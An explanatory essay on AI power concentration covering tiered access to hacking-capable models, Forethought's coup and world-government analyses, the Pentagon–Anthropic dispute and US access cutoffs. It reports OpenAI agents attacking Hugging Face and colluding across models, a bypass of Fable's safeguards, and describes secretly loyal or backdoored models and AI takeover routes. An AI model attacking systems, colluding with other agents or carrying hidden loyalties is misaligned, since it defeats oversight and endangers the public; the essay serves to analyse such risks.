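By late November, vetted organisations could use a newer version, Mythos 5.2, for about a third of the original price. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that the public gets the same underlying model under the name Fable 5.2, with safeguards that block or limit risky work. In one of Anthropic's tests, its generally available Opus 5.5 rediscovered 81% of a set of known vulnerabilities with its safeguards off, compared with 78% for Mythos 5.1, which only vetted organisations could use. So ordinary customers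 may already have a model with much the same ability, though they don't have permission to use that ability.

### The limits on Astra

OpenAI made a similar split in September when it released GPT-6 Astra, its first model at the "Critical" level for hacking. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), the public version reviews and patches code but refuses to write proof-of-concept exploits, which show that an attacker could use a flaw.

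The small group of testers who got the full abilities includes the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, but OpenAI wouldn't name the companies when Fortune (2026) asked. Keeping the names secret might protect the companies from attackers, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether OpenAI favours its business partners. OpenAI sees defensive security as a critical source of revenue, so it has a financial interest in whom it approves.

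### Three routes to a coup

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, considers how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize power in an established democracy. The paper is about systems far more capable than those of 2025. These systems would surpass the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking. It describes three routes to a coup, which need different kinds of concentration.

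**AI workforces loyal to a few leaders.** Even a dictator needs soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. A leader who replaced them with obedient AI systems would no longer need anyone's consent. This could happen even if there were many labs and none was far ahead. Thirty evenly matched companies could sell robots to an army, and a coup would still be possible if all the robots obeyed the president.

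Safeguards have to cover how governments use AI as well as how labs build it. Forethought wants AI systems to follow the law even when a leader tells them not to, and no single person to command enough military AI to stage a coup. Orders could pass through several human officers or need approval from several senior officials, and courts might be able to veto them. Governments might also forbid autonomous weapons from firing on the country's own citizens. These rules are hardest to apply in a constitutional crisis, when two authorities each claim the law is on their side and the AI has to obey one of them.

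**Hidden loyalties.** A lab's chief executive could instruct the AI systems that do the lab's research to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation could pass the loyalty on to its successors, and an army or a ministry could eventually buy one of them. This is most dangerous if one lab is so far ahead that nobody else has the skill to find the hidden loyalty, and if many institutions depend on its models.

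To prevent this, Forethought recommends independent audits with access to the model's internals, training data and code. Different teams should control different stages of development, and the lab should record a digital fingerprint of the finished model so that others can detect later changes. Security has to protect against the lab's own executives too. The embedded evaluators at Anthropic can't see the architecture of its models, so even the best current access falls short of what these audits require.

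Forethought also wants armies to buy AI from several independent suppliers. Suppose each supplier has a 5% chance of selling systems with a hidden loyalty. If an army has three suppliers and a plotter needs control of two of them, the chance that at least two are compromised is

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%

compared with 5% for a single supplier. But plotters in the past have sometimes needed only a few battalions, as long as they could stop other forces from intervening. If any one supplier's systems were enough for a coup, having three would raise the risk to 14%. More suppliers help only if the others' systems can resist, and if the suppliers don't all rely on one lab's AI to design their products.

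A few people with exclusive access to much better AI than everyone else's could seize power by hacking into military systems, or by designing new weapons and having automated factories build them. Even an army that uses no AI would be at risk. The danger depends on both the gap between labs and how power is distributed within the leading lab. If thousands of employees can use the best model, plotters will find it hard to hide what they are doing. But once AI does the research, perhaps only a handful of executives will need access.

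The proposed remedy is to share each capability as widely as is safe. The public could have AI that gives good strategic advice, while employees and auditors should be able to use AI that is good at AI research. Several government bodies should oversee military research. AI that is good at hacking should go first to people who secure critical systems, with several parties monitoring them, and then to others.

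Project Glasswing roughly follows this order, but its partners use Mythos on Anthropic's terms and don't hold the weights. They know how capable the model is, which makes it harder for Anthropic to hide a large advance in hacking. But if Anthropic cut them off, they would have no model of their own. A rival lab is a stronger check because it has its own model.

A leader who wants power could try to remove these safeguards. Forethought still thinks they would help, because many people who would take an easy opportunity to seize power wouldn't go to great lengths to create one.

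### Could the first developer govern the world?

A group that seized power in the leading country might also gain power over other countries. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), labelled a work in progress, describes a project that builds AGI and aligns it, so that the project's board decides what the AGI does. If the AGI quickly improves itself into a superintelligence, the project could automate almost the whole economy, disarm other countries and stop anyone from building a rival system. The project could choose to hand power back, but nobody could force it to.

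This depends on how fast AI improves, how long the acceleration lasts and how far the project can continue without outside help. Suppose the leader is seven weeks ahead (the median stay at the top of Epoch AI's index) and automated research makes progress s times faster. By the time the second lab reaches the same point, the leader has made progress that would have taken 7s weeks at the old pace.

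| Speed-up from automated research | Leader's advantage, at the old pace |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 14 weeks |
| 10 times | 1.3 years |
| 100 times | 13 years |

A small speed-up would give the leader a better product but would hardly let it disarm China. If the speed-up were 100-fold, the leader might have technology that nobody else understood, but only seven weeks would have passed on the calendar, and the second lab could soon accelerate just as quickly. Factories and robots take time to build, and the leader would still need chips from suppliers that might refuse to sell.

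Forethought considers a private company the least likely to become a world government, because its own government has an army and can monitor it or take it over. A government project has no such authority over it, though other countries could threaten war or withhold chipmaking equipment unless they got the model weights. But a government could stop a company only if it acted in time. In July 2026, OpenAI took a week to realise that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and the US government could hardly have known sooner.

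Forethought tentatively sees this as another reason for its Intelsat-style coalition. It wants the founding agreement to be temporary, because a permanent one would fix the rules before anyone, including the AGI, had time to think about them. The proposal would also set countries' voting power in advance, because a country could otherwise gain votes after AGI by creating millions of digital citizens.

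### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Governments can put pressure on a lab without taking it over. Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon and was the first frontier developer to put its models on classified government networks. It refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), and neither side gave way.

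In March 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove the company's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in work for the department. The government relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court.

In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled for Anthropic. She found that the law in her case covers sabotage by an adversary, not a supplier that openly limits how customers use its product, and that the government had unconstitutionally punished the company for its criticism. She also noted that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after calling it a danger.

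A month later, an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. That law covers anyone who may "manipulate" a product, and the majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the judges didn't doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but said the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The ruling leaves other federal agencies free to use Claude. But Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns that contractors whose services depend on Claude face legal risk and disruption unless Anthropic wins.

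Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed this request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to a rehearing, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

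The dispute exposes a weakness in using contracts between labs and governments as a check on coups. Forethought considers this check promising, partly because a government can't change a supplier's terms on its own. But a government can drop that supplier and buy from a competitor with looser terms. This is easier with several labs, so competition that limits each lab's power can also weaken the limits a lab places on the state. A sole supplier could bargain harder, but the government would also have a much stronger reason to seize it.

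The appeals court's reasoning could also cause problems for AI that refuses illegal orders, the main protection against a loyal robot army. The Pentagon asked only for lawful uses, so a model that refused only unlawful orders might be acceptable. But someone has to decide which orders are lawful, and in a coup that might be the person giving the orders.

The Pentagon has a reasonable case too. Voters didn't choose Anthropic's managers, and an army that depends on a company's permission has handed over part of its authority. It would be better for Congress to decide whether the military may use AI for mass surveillance or autonomous killing, and for every supplier to follow the same rules.

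### Countries that can be cut off

An order in June 2026 showed how much foreign customers depended on the American government. On the 12th, the government told Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order applied even to the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

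The order gave no details of the danger. Anthropic believed the danger was a way around Fable's safeguards that had exposed a few minor, already known flaws. It objected that other companies' public models could find the same flaws, but it complied. Fable returned after 18 days, and Mythos had returned slightly earlier for organisations the government approved, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models* reports that Anthropic had tightened its safeguards and offered the government more early access to its models.

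Fortune (2026) reports that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Washington also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. A German hospital that relied on Fable could therefore have lost it overnight because of a decision in which neither the hospital nor its government had any say.

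A country can reduce this dependence by building its own data centres, but catching up is expensive. In February 2025, the European Commission announced plans for four AI "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. If each chip equals 2.3 H100e, the four would have 920,000 H100e, about half of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. The chips would probably come from American designers, so Washington could restrict them as well.

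Open-weight models are a cheaper way for a country to gain independence. Once it has downloaded the weights, it can keep running the model whatever the US government or a lab decides. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer is far too small to compete at the frontier, but it could run such a model for many researchers. The best open-weight models are about four months behind the frontier, which matters little to most hospitals but could matter a great deal to a country under cyberattack. Chinese companies make many of the strongest open-weight models. Without the training data, a buyer would find it harder to detect a hidden loyalty in a model.

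Forethought's proposed coalition would give most of these countries little say. Forethought argues that the United States wouldn't accept a global democracy, and that including authoritarian populations could make dictatorship more likely. In a survey of 24 countries, 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join. After June, countries left outside might reasonably want more than promises and a share of the benefits, such as a system that Washington couldn't switch off.

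### Whether several developers would check one another

One response to all these dangers is to make sure that several developers reach AGI at about the same time. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein support a version of this for AI systems that act on their own. Suppose each system has a 10% chance of sharing human values. If one system defeats all the others, humanity has a 10% chance of a good outcome. If there are many systems, about a tenth will share those values, and people might survive by joining alliances, as small countries do. The same reasoning applies to companies, since a chief executive who wanted to seize power would have to overcome rivals with equally good systems.

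In their model, whether several powers survive depends on timing. The leader takes A days to prepare an attack that would permanently disable its rival. The rival is L days behind and needs D days to prepare a defence. The leader ends up alone if

A < L + D

This is almost certain with a lag of about 60 days, a six-day attack and a three-day defence, but the chance falls to about 0.3% with a lag of 15 days and a 30-day attack. A smaller gap between developers therefore protects the balance, as does a faster defence, which Project Glasswing tries to provide.

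But in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, labs race hardest when the gap is small. If no lab can dominate, every lab may feel unable to stop for safety tests. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also worry that powerful AI systems could keep fighting one another, with humanity caught in the middle. They still tentatively prefer several systems to one, but say that a high enough risk of lasting conflict would reverse this preference.

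The developers might also cooperate against everyone else. Three companies could agree to keep newcomers out, or support the same president in return for contracts. Forethought hopes that AI systems from different labs could monitor one another, but the July breach gives some reason for doubt, because OpenAI's agents cooperated even though they ran on several different models. Those agents all came from one developer and had similar tasks, though, so models from competing labs might cooperate less readily.

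Finally, each extra developer is another place from which a dangerous capability could spread. Anthropic could keep Mythos from criminals only until a less careful company built something similar. This matters less for hacking than for biological weapons, because software defenders can use a short delay to fix their software. For biological weapons, outside inspectors rather than rivals would have to provide most of the check on a lab's power.
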